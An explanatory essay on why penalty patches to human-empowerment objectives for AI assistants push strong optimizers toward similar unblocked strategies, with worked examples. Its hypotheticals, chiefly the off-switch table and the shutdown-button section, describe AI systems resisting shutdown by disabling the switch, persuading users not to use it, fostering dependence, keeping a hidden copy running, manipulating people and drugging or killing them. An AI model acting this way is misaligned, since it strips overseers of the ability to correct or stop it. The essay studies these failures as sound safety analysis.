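# The nearest unblocked strategy argument against patching human-empowerment objectives

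## Empowerment as a goal for assistants, and why designers add penalties

The nearest unblocked strategy argument in AI safety concerns what happens when designers repair a flawed objective by adding penalties. Designers give an AI system a formula for scoring its options, find that an option they dislike scores highly, and subtract points for it. According to the argument, a system that searches many options and reliably takes the highest-scoring one will then choose the most similar option that the penalty does not cover, so the unwanted behaviour returns in a slightly different form.

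The argument matters for proposals that AI assistants should increase people's power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever they might choose. Proponents have written formulas for that power. The oldest and best known is *empowerment*, which measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Critics have found cases where a high score on such a formula comes with an outcome nobody wanted, and the natural fix is to add a penalty.

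### Helping without knowing the goal

Most research on assistance instead has the machine infer what the person wants. In an *assistance game*, the standard formal version, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) identify two ways this inference can fail. The machine needs a model of how people act on their goals, and real people do not always act as the model assumes. It also needs a list of candidate goals, which may not include the true one.

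They illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses goals mistakenly concludes that the person wants B and opens that door. A robot that tries to widen the person's control opens both B and C, which avoids the mistake. It has no reason to open A or D, because neither would let the person reach a new place. The person does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

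Another reason not to guess people's goals is that people may not know them or may change them, as Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They compare a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make its own decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and design an assistant that forms no belief about anyone's actual goals. It needs only a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. Their working hypothesis is that such an assistant could be both safe and useful.

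Autonomy also matters. When heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person. Both get the person to the far end, but only clearing the path lets them walk on their own and choose where to stop.

Health, money, knowledge and freedom of movement help with nearly any goal. Safety researchers usually raise this as a worry, since it gives an AI system with almost any goal a reason to gather power for itself. Advocates of empowerment argue that it also lets an assistant help people by increasing their power, without needing a detailed model of human values, which is hard to write down and dangerous to get slightly wrong. In tests favourable to empowerment, Du and colleagues found that guessing the person's goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and that empowerment works better when the list is long or wrong.

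### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, designed the original measure to assess how well placed any creature is, not to give assistants a goal. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account look like different goods, but each gives the creature that has it more options, and the three researchers set out to measure those options directly.

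They built the measure on *mutual information*, which is how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a panel has eight buttons, each wired to its own lamp in another room. Someone watching the lamps, who thinks every button equally likely, would need three yes-or-no questions to find out which button a person pressed. Seeing which lamp lights up answers all three, so the mutual information between button and lamp is three bits. If a random lamp lit up whichever button the person pressed, the watcher would learn nothing about the button, and the mutual information would be zero.

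The figure also depends on how the person chooses. Someone who always presses the same button tells the watcher nothing new, even with perfect wiring. Klyubin and colleagues removed this dependence by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions starting now, *S* is the state *n* steps later, *I* is the mutual information between them, and *p(a)* is the probability of picking each sequence. Communication engineers call this maximum *channel capacity*, the most information a line can carry however the sender chooses messages. In this case the person's actions are the message and the world is the line. The maximizing *p(a)* is used only to compute the score. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that it differs from how an empowerment-driven agent actually behaves. Empowerment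 therefore measures what someone could do from their current state, regardless of what they go on to do.

Suppose a person can reliably reach any of *k* distinct outcomes. If they choose each with equal probability, a watcher has log₂ *k* bits of uncertainty about the outcome before learning the choice and none afterward. No other way of choosing removes more uncertainty, because uncertainty over *k* outcomes never exceeds log₂ *k*. The person's empowerment is therefore log₂ *k*, which is 3 bits for *k* = 8 and 6 bits for *k* = 64.

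Since the scale is logarithmic, doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit. Going from 8 outcomes to 16 adds a whole bit, while going from 64 to 72 adds about 0.17. Extra actions that lead to the same outcomes add nothing, so 64 buttons wired to eight lamps still give 3 bits. Unreliability also lowers empowerment. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what the person chose one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect switch.

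But a switch that always does the opposite is worth a full bit again, because anyone who knows the wiring can still tell from the result which option the person chose. The formula has no term for what the person meant to happen.

In the 2005 definition, *S* is a reading on the agent's own sensors. Control that the agent never perceives does not count, so a person who unknowingly makes one particular neuron fire gains no empowerment from it. The sensor also limits the score. Klyubin and colleagues gave a simulated creature a sensor with sixteen states, so its empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Later work on assistants mostly takes *S* to be the state of the world. The choice matters because a mirror, which shows a person their every movement, can raise the sensor version of the score without giving them power over anything else.

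### From a measure to an assistant

Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should keep human empowerment high, as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. Du and colleagues then made empowerment part of an assistant's training reward. They added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. The coefficient sets how much empowerment counts relative to the rest of the reward.

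Exact channel capacity is practical to compute only in small worlds, so trained assistants use estimates. In a grid of movable blocks, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For continuous motion, where counting states isn't very informative, they used the variance of the simulated end states. This assumes that noise is small and the same everywhere. Otherwise, an assistant could raise the variance by making the world more erratic, which would reduce the person's control.

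Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum with effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions people actually take and the states that follow. They did so for a practical reason: training data include what people do, but not what a more capable person might have done. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant for programmers learns to write the text that another language model finds predictable, leaving the decisions to the programmer. A bound on empowerment justifies this rule under certain assumptions.

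The goal-based alternative replaces channels with goals. For each possible goal, Heitzig and Potham take the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. They raise each probability to a power greater than one (they suggest squaring), add up the results and take the logarithm. For *k* goals that the person can reach immediately and with certainty, this again gives log₂ *k*. Squaring gives more weight to reliable goals: two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance give 0 bits. In effect, the measure counts attainable goals, with doubtful ones counting for less. A panel with its wires crossed scores badly because people who try to reach a goal through it fail. Someone must supply the list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them.

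### What a high score can reward

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, constructed a case in which a useless assistant gets a higher empowerment score than a helpful one. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The helpful assistant makes all four goals reachable. The useless one blocks every goal and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing else.

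On the board, the person can at each step flip one of seven switches or leave them alone, which makes eight choices per step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes thirteen histories, or about 3.70 bits. The switches score more than 5 bits higher on empowerment, and the gap grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. The environment is artificial, and nobody has shown that a trained assistant would find such a board. But the cause is ordinary. Human goals are few and coarse, a room contains far more adjustable detail than anyone cares about, and channel capacity includes all of it.

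Another objection is that people do not always want to be as empowered as possible, even when they care about every option available to them. A pilot who lands gives up the option to keep flying, and someone who buys dinner can no longer spend that money on other things. A tourist who goes down in a submarine, or a protester who has friends tie her to a tree, accepts a severe loss of options because the commitment is the point of the act. In a simulated moon landing, Du and colleagues found that when they set the coefficient on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering.

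Advocates answer that many of these losses bring something in return. Spending money on an evening with friends can bring social standing and support, and the submarine trip gives the person knowledge and a good story to tell. An assistant would favor hovering only if it ignored what happens when the fuel runs out. On this view the true exceptions are small pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, and an assistant could handle those with a modest learned model of the person's tastes.

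This answer handles some of the examples, but it gives up the claim that empowerment is enough. To tell when a person may give up options for nothing in return, an assistant also needs a model of what the person wants, which the approach set out to avoid. Some of the hard cases are serious. Several countries permit assisted death, and a person who asks for it is asking for an empowerment of zero. Some advocates hold that any well-designed assistant would rightly prevent this, since relieving the suffering would usually remove the wish. Others reply that a person who must defeat the assistant before they can give up power does not have much power over it.

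There is also a dispute about whether the assistant would try to change the person. Defenders note that the formula contains no term for anyone's values, so the assistant gains nothing by altering them. That is correct for a single state, where the score depends only on what the person *could* do. But if the assistant adds up scores over months, the total also depends on what the person actually does, because that affects which states come next. A person who habitually uses up options will end up in lower-scoring states than one who preserves them, so the assistant could raise the total by persuading the first to live like the second. How strong this incentive would be in practice is unknown, since the assistants built so far mostly work in small games.

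Empowering one person can also disempower another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments. One person's channel capacity doesn't account for the effect on the bystander. Heitzig and Potham address this in the objective itself by combining everyone's power and giving the most weight to those who have least. A designer who has already built a one-person assistant would more likely add a penalty for harm to others.

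### Penalties, constraints and patches

People who build empowerment measures expect *reward hacking*, which is scoring highly on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which concerns the empowerment of the agents rather than their users, warns that optimizing empowerment can encourage gaming of the metric, and recommends pairing it with measures of task success and explicit safety checks. A designer can build such a check into the objective in two ways.

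A *penalty* is a number that the designer subtracts from an option's score. If *E* is the measure, *c* the amount of the unwanted thing and λ the weight on each unit, the system maximizes *E* − λ*c*. A *constraint* forbids some options, and the system maximizes *E* over the rest. Either one is a *patch* when the designer adds it to an objective after seeing or foreseeing a specific bad behaviour.

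Suppose an assistant can tidy its user's workshop, which puts 8 outcomes within reach (3 bits), or seize the neighbour's workshop for the user, which gives 64 (6 bits). Seizure still scores higher after a 2-bit penalty, 4 to 3, but a 4-bit penalty reverses the order, 2 to 3. If the neighbour has better tools and seizure offers 256 outcomes (8 bits), it scores higher again despite the 4-bit penalty. Each bit of penalty offsets only one doubling of the outcomes. A constraint against seizure would hold however many outcomes seizure offered. It would also hold if the neighbour's workshop were on fire and everyone wanted the assistant to go in, which is one reason designers often prefer penalties to constraints.

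Klyubin and colleagues used both a penalty and a hard limit in their 2005 experiments. They ran an evolutionary search for the best sensor for a simulated creature on a grid, where the sensor compares the strength of a signal at a set of nearby points. They subtracted a tiny penalty for each point, to favour designs with fewer points, and allowed at most twenty. Near the source of the signal, the best sensors scored 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, so the search had used every point allowed. The penalty made no difference because the twentieth point still added about 0.07 bits. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 0.1 bits per point would have stopped the search at fourteen.

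With the sensor fixed and the creature's movements left to evolve, the tiny penalty did have an effect. Far from the source, extra movements gave no extra control, and the search cut the set to two or three. A penalty that small removes only what adds almost nothing to the score.

To add either a penalty or a ban, designers have to describe the behaviour they are targeting, as a quantity *c* to penalize or as a set of options to exclude. An option outside that description keeps its full score.

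## How a penalty moves a strong optimizer to the next allowed strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, set out the argument in the *Nearest unblocked strategy* entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. The argument concerns *strong optimizers*, systems that reliably take the highest-scoring option from a large set.

Let *U* be the objective and *X* the option with the highest score. The designers dislike *X*, so they choose a set of options *P* that they believe covers everything objectionable about it, and they subtract a penalty λ from every option in that set. The system now maximizes

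$$U'(x) = U(x) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \in P]$$

where the last factor is 1 for options in *P* and 0 for all others. Let *X′* be the best option outside *P*. Once λ exceeds the gap *U*(*X*) − *U*(*X′*), the system switches from *X* to *X′*. Raising λ further changes nothing, so a penalty of a hundred points and a penalty of a million lead to the same place. The system never loses more than the gap, and when the gap is small it has given up almost nothing.

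*X′* resembles *X* when other options share the features that gave *X* its high score. In the workshop example, seizure scores well because it gives access to the tools inside. Tricking the neighbour into lending the workshop, or paying someone else to seize it, gives the same access. Such options keep nearly the whole score and differ from *X* only in the detail that the penalty covers. The *nearest unblocked strategy* is the option most like *X* that still scores highly. The arithmetic alone does not guarantee this resemblance, because if the score of *X* came from a combination of features that no other option shared, the next-best option could be quite different and might be harmless.

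### Happiness and drugs

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy, and at first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the system administers heroin. It switches to cocaine and, once they have penalized every prohibited drug, to inventing an unlisted one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign that makes people take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty on persuading people to use drugs, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish and the problem seems solved. But it keeps getting smarter until it can stop the programmers from editing its goal. It then finds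 that it could alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

The programmers in the story have several advantages. They see every plan before the system carries it out, the system does not deceive them, and for most of the story it lets them edit its goal. Each patch also works on the system that exists when they write it, but the problem returns each time the system becomes able to consider more options. Yudkowsky concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the system kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections indefinitely, but he advises against relying on that.

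Similarly, when a legislature bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the new rule. Yudkowsky treats this as weak support for the argument, because people obeying laws are a poor model of an algorithm.

### What the argument requires

The argument applies to a system with a penalty in its objective only if three conditions hold. The system must choose options by their consequences, or run some other search that could arrive at *X′* for the same reason it arrived at *X*. The domain must be rich, with options around *X* too numerous and complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all. The designers must also lack an exact specification of what they value in that domain.

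Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so a penalty for playing in the centre does what its author intended. A program cannot find another square that works almost like the centre but escapes the penalty, because the board has only nine squares and anyone can check them all.

Chess is far too large to check in this way, and no human player can say exactly which moves are good. But the rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so a chess program can judge its moves by whether they lead to one, and its programmers don't have to ban bad moves one by one. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early program that tries to win but plays badly, and for some strange reason keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

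Empowerment assistants differ in how much they search. The assistant that Heitzig and Potham describe searches over consequences. It uses a model of the world to estimate how much long-run power people would have in each state its actions might lead to, and it favours the actions with higher estimates, though it does not always take the best one. The copilot that Du and colleagues trained does not plan ahead in this way, but its training searched over behaviours, and a penalty in the training reward would change which behaviour that search settled on.

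*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a programming assistant trained to reproduce the longest continuations of human-written text whose cumulative likelihood, as judged by a language model, stays above a threshold. This procedure doesn't compare the futures open to the programmer. If the designers blocked one continuation, the assistant would offer some other stretch of predictable code, and the change would not push it towards gaining influence over the programmer. Whether the argument applies to an empowerment assistant therefore depends on how the assistant chooses its actions, and it largely doesn't apply to one that imitates predictable text.

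The richness of the domain depends on where the assistant works. In a small grid world, a programmer can list every state and check whether a patch covers all the bad ones, so the argument has little force. For the same reason, a patch's success there is weak evidence that it would work in a house or an office, where there is no obvious limit to the number of ways to keep someone from pressing a button. An assistant that does its job well also makes the domain richer, because its purpose is to add to what people can do, and each addition may be missing from the designers' list.

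### Could an exact count of outcomes escape the argument?

Empowerment is a formula, so if a perfect simulator could count every state a person can reach, the assistant would have an exact specification of its goal, as a chess program does. Perhaps nobody would then need to patch the objective.

The comparison fails because checkmate is what chess players mean by winning, while the number of reachable states is only part of what people mean by power. Suppose Anna and Ben can each reach 64 outcomes, Anna with tools she operates herself and Ben by asking an assistant that has always complied so far. An exact count gives each of them 6 bits. But Ben would lose most of his outcomes if the assistant stopped complying, and the count doesn't measure whether it will.

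Heitzig and Potham's measure explicitly has the same feature. They calculate the probability that a person attains a goal, assuming that the assistant follows its own policy. The calculation treats the assistant's cooperation as a fact about the world, like the wiring between a button and a lamp. This is reasonable for measuring what a person can get done, but it does not distinguish Anna from Ben.

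To tell them apart, a designer would have to specify what each person could reach if the assistant behaved differently. The assistant might refuse to help, be absent, or work against them, and each assumption gives a different number. Choosing among these numbers means deciding what it is to be in control. Persuasion raises the same difficulty. If an assistant talks Ben out of a choice, the count of what he could do stays the same. Whether he was really in control depends on whether the assistant informed or manipulated him, and nobody has a definition of that difference as exact as the rules of chess. Even with an exact count, the designers would lack a specification of what they care about, which is who is really in control.

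Designers might try instructing the assistant to increase people's power "but not by taking control". Yudkowsky responds to instructions of this kind with the example of the word *poisonous*. The set of molecules that poison people is enormously complicated to describe chemically, but "don't use anything poisonous" seems simple to people because their minds have already grouped those molecules together. If designers could encode everything people value, they could tell a system to do *X* except in worthless ways, and would need no patches. Otherwise, they have to convey the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable methods through examples. Yudkowsky thinks a few labelled examples would leave most of that boundary undetermined, although other researchers hope that a trained system would infer the general rule.

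### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result about objectives that omit part of what people care about. In the paper's model, a person's utility rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. A robot maximizes a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that depends on only *J* of those attributes (*J* < *L*) and rises with each of them. All *L* attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

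Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose for simplicity that none can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. These values reach the limit (1 + 1 + 49 + 49) and give the designer a total of 16. The system's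 proxy contains only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two equally at the expense of the others, the designer's total improves at first and peaks at 20, when all four quantities are at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the designer eventually ended up worse off whichever pair of attributes the proxy contained.

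A floor of zero limits the damage in this example. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully maximizes an incomplete proxy brings the person's utility to that level or below. The result holds for any method of optimization and any choice of the *J* attributes. The first condition is also necessary. Where it fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxies while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

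One way to patch the proxy is to add a forgotten attribute to it. This raises *J* by one, but as long as *J* remains below *L*, the theorem still applies and the losses fall on the attributes that are still missing. The theorem concerns things a robot neglects because they earn no points, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns similar strategies. A robot may neglect these things without doing anything that resembles the behaviour its designers banned.

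The assumption about shared resources determines how much of this carries over to empowerment. If the proxy counts the outcomes within a person's reach and omits, among other things, their ability to stop the assistant, the theorem matters only where raising the count uses up something that people value. Often it doesn't, since teaching someone to read, for example, adds many outcomes and needn't reduce their control over the assistant. But a person who can stop the assistant will sometimes do so, which also stops its help, so raising the count does compete with preserving that ability.

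Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove results in favour of correction. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain on the proxy would be a real gain, but the robot would then have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The person could instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the best outcome the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off immediately. Revision works better with an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The person can put the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, let the robot run briefly, and then revise. Every round leaves the person better off as long as some attributes still matter more than others and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the interval between revisions. If the robot also holds omitted attributes constant,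 and the person chooses each proxy suitably, the process ends at the best state available.

Repeated correction can work, but one condition of the proof is that the robot does not interfere with the person's ability to correct it. An assistant that maximizes a count of outcomes may have a reason to interfere.

### What an off switch is worth in bits

Suppose an assistant with an off switch is scored by log₂ of the number of outcomes its user can reach over a year, given how she is likely to behave. When it gives ordinary help, she sometimes switches it off, the projects that depend on it lapse, and she can still reach 8 outcomes, for a score of 3 bits.

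The assistant has three ways to keep its help going. It can disable the switch, which lets her reach 64 outcomes. It can talk her out of using the switch, which gives 60 because it occasionally fails. It can also arrange her work so that too much depends on the assistant for anyone to switch it off, which gives 56 because the arrangement takes time to build. These numbers are invented, but it matters that the three are close together and far above 8.

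The designers see the assistant disable the switch, so they subtract 4 bits for that behaviour. They apply the same penalty to each new behaviour as it appears. In the table, bold type marks the highest score at each stage.

| What the assistant does | Outcomes | Score in bits | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps and leaves the switch alone | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |
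| Disables the switch | 64 | **6.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Talks her out of using the switch | 60 | 5.91 | **5.91** | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Makes too much depend on it for anyone to switch it off | 56 | 5.81 | 5.81 | **5.81** | 1.81 |

The first patch penalizes disabling the switch by 4 bits, but the assistant loses only 0.09 bits because it talks the user out of using the switch instead. After the second patch, it makes her dependent on it and loses another 0.10 bits. A penalty of 400 bits would have produced the same sequence. The assistant loses a substantial amount only after the third patch, when no remaining strategy scores higher than ordinary help, and it then does what the designers wanted.

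Suppose the designers upgrade the assistant, and the new version discovers a fifth option, which is to keep a copy of itself running on a machine that the switch does not control. This gives 48 outcomes, or 5.58 bits, and beats ordinary help by more than 2.5 bits. The older version would also have chosen this option if it had known how to make a copy. Ordinary help wins only when the penalties cover every available option that gives more than 8 outcomes, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

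The off switch is so easily outweighed because it adds very little to the count. If the user can reach 64 outcomes and turning the assistant off is one more, the total rises to 65, a gain of 0.02 bits. Even the most generous method, which counts every outcome once with the assistant on and once with it off, only doubles the total, and that adds one bit. Keeping the help going adds 3 bits in this example. An assistant that maximizes the count will give up the switch for any such gain.

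A designer could give the off switch a bonus. For ordinary help to tie with disabling the switch, the bonus would have to be worth 56 outcomes, since 8 + 56 = 64. If a better assistant could bring 1,024 outcomes within reach by disabling the switch, while ordinary help still gave 8, the bonus would need to be 1,016. The more the assistant can add by disabling the switch, the larger the bonus has to be. The bonus also reflects a judgment that being able to stop the assistant matters more than other abilities. Counting outcomes was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. For a single person's power, the bonus is also ruled out by neutrality, an axiom behind Heitzig and Potham's measure under which being able to switch the assistant off counts the same as being able to attain any other goal to the same degree.

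Proponents have themselves predicted effects like the first two tricks in the table. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, warns that an assistant with such an objective might strategically manipulate human beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. It also says that these effects would occur only when they increase people's total power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This is a fair point if the measure captures what people mean by power, but if it undervalues the ability to stop the assistant, an increase in the total is no evidence that the refusal was good for anyone.

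### Eurisko and the rules of a war game

In a documented case from the 1980s, rule-makers patched a game against a search program. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and trade-offs. According to Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III*, each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and a fleet could contain up to a hundred different ships. The game's designers had built a detailed mathematical model that convinced them about twenty enormous ships were optimal, and most players brought a similar fleet.

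Eurisko simulated battles between candidate fleets and looked for what the winners had in common. It and Lenat arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5, but Eurisko's fleet could absorb its losses and the enemy's could not. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If the battle went badly, Lenat could leave that ship alone in the front line, repair the others behind it, and start again. He won the 1981 tournament without having played the game before.

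The organizers changed the rules to remove the features that had won. They banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless, and stopped players from building fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier. They also slowed a manoeuvre in which damaged warships instantly swapped places with fuel ships at the rear, which was powerful when the fuel ships were warships too. Eurisko then helped design a new fleet for 1982, mostly very fast ships with no armour, and Lenat won again. Lenat reports in a companion paper that the changes had created more loopholes than they had closed. One new loophole led a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet.

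Human players did similar things. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of proposed changes, complains that many players used robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, and suggests a more specific rule against robots. Other players bought a single large battery of weapons that they did not intend to fight with, because the damage rules wore down a lone battery in stages instead of destroying it. One commenter on the draft was already worried that a new rule about concentrated fire would let players hide a huge warship between two small fighters.

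The case supports the claim that patching a rich set of rules creates new openings, but it fits the word "nearest" less well, because the main ships of the 1982 fleet were fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the slow, armoured ships of 1981. The self-sinking ship fits better, because sinking damaged ships got them out of the way, as swapping places had.

Eurisko was also not a strong optimizer working alone. Lenat checked its results about every twelve hours of running time, discarded rules he thought were bad, and credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and the program with 40 per cent. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the victories may have had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, since simulating many battles by almost any method might have been enough to win. If so, the case is weaker evidence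 about powerful AI but stronger evidence about rules, because even a modest search would have found openings that the people who wrote the rules had missed.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

People draw two conclusions from the argument. The *strong claim* is that patching never ends safely, because there is always another unblocked strategy. The *weak claim* is that finding no problems in a test after a patch gives little evidence about how a more capable system will behave.

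The strong claim does not hold in general. If the table above listed every option, including the hidden copy, a fourth patch would be the last one needed. Patching can also be completed in tic-tac-toe, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe conditions under which repeated correction keeps improving the outcome.

Eurisko offers another counterexample. The program gave each of its rules a score for usefulness, and one rule soon rose nearly to the maximum. Lenat eventually discovered that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He then moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rules could not modify. This removed the access that such tricks relied on, so he did not have to list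 the ways a rule might claim undeserved credit.

Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems should act only within categories their designers have approved, so that an option nobody has thought of is forbidden by default. This rule would hamper an empowerment assistant, which exists partly to help people with goals that nobody predicted. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that adding ad hoc penalties to an explicit objective looks doomed, but he expects sensible designers to avoid building such systems.

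The weak claim requires much less. A test shows which option a system chose from those it could find. After the third patch in the table, the assistant helps its user and leaves the switch alone, but it would behave the same way whether no better option existed or it had not found one yet.

The same patch can fail far more often against a system that knows more strategies. Suppose a patch covers 99 per cent of the possible ways to keep someone from using an off switch, and each way a system discovers has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping the patch. If the system knows 10 ways, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them escapes. With 100 ways the chance falls to about 37 per cent, and with 500 it falls below 1 per cent. A test on the system that knows only 10 ways would therefore usually find no failure.

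Real strategies are not independent, so a patch that captures the right concept might cover all 500, while one that misses a whole family of strategies might fail much sooner than the calculation suggests. A clean test cannot easily tell these patches apart, since the weaker system may not know any of the missed strategies. The test is more informative if the system's abilities and surroundings will not change afterward. Developers usually intend to improve both, and Yudkowsky worries that the pressure to make today's system behave well favours patches that a more capable successor will get around.

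## What happened when measures of human power were patched

Researchers have repaired two formulas for human power several times, mostly on paper. In some cases, the system would move to an option that had scored well all along and that the patch did not cover, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. In others, the bad option scored poorly until the repair made it attractive. This second problem is a specification error, meaning the designer wrote down the wrong formula, and a careful check can find it before anyone builds the system. Comparing an option's score before and after the repair usually shows which problem occurred.

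### Repairing a shutdown button

In 2024 an alignment researcher proposed building AI systems whose only goal is *corrigibility*, meaning that they help the people in charge notice and correct the systems' mistakes. He began with a toy problem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had posed in 2015. The system moves first, then a person, then the system again. The person can press a button to ask the system to shut down. The system earns points for paperclips if nobody presses the button, and 100 points for shutting down if somebody does.

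This system always obeys the button, but it acts before humans can press it. If paperclips are easy to make, it can expect trillions of points as long as nobody presses the button, so it starts by sealing the button in concrete or killing everyone who could reach it. If paperclips are hard to make, it presses the button itself and gets the 100 points.

If the designers replace the button with a spoken command, the system can no longer bury the button or press it, but it can paralyse everyone at once before anyone speaks. If shutting down brings a higher reward, it can frighten someone into giving the order. The designers might then ask whether an imagined onlooker *would have* told the system to stop. Killing people doesn't change the answer, and a lower reward for shutting down removes the reason to frighten anyone. But the system still gets a higher score when the answer is no, so it has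 a reason to manipulate the onlooker, for example by making its own simulation of that person slightly less accurate.

The first of these moves fits the argument exactly, because paralysing everyone would have worked just as well when there was a button. The second fits less well, because tampering with a simulation earned nothing until the designers' patch made the simulation count. Both moves arise because the system scores more with one answer than with the other, and neither patch changed this.

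The 2015 paper's method, *utility indifference*, was meant to remove the cause. It adjusts the score so that the system's expected score is about the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The system then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. Its goal is still to make paperclips, and people can obstruct that in many other ways. In the researcher's example, a system that is indifferent to the button has a bioweapon and releases it to prevent such obstruction. Killing people scored well before the patch and still does, so this case also fits the argument.

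His own sketch gave 100 points for following the person's commands and deducted 200 for manipulating them. He pointed out that this scheme depends entirely on what "manipulate" means. Almost any action has some tiny chance of changing a person's values, so a strict reading would penalize nearly everything. He came to see manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment, and set out to measure power.

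### Measuring whether actions matter

On his account, a person has power when the world comes to suit their values because of what they do. He first measured this by comparing the result of a person's action with the result of doing nothing. But a system might read the person's values from their body language, wait for them to do anything at all, and then arrange the world to suit those values. The person would score highly on this measure, although their choice of action had made no difference.

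He therefore imagined cases in which a person acts on one set of values while everything else about them reflects another. In these cases, a system that responds to the person's actions serves the first set of values, while a system that reads their body language does not.

In his example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. The formula subtracts 13.3, the average she would get if the orders came from someone with random tastes, leaving a power of about 31. Servants who always follow the order raise her power to about 57. Servants who ignore the order and always bring her favourite reduce it to zero, even though she eats better than before.

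The score averages over many sets of values a person might have. If the average were weighted by the person's likely values, the system could raise the score by making their values more random. The designer prevented this by fixing the weights in advance, with more weight on simple values, so the system can't change them.

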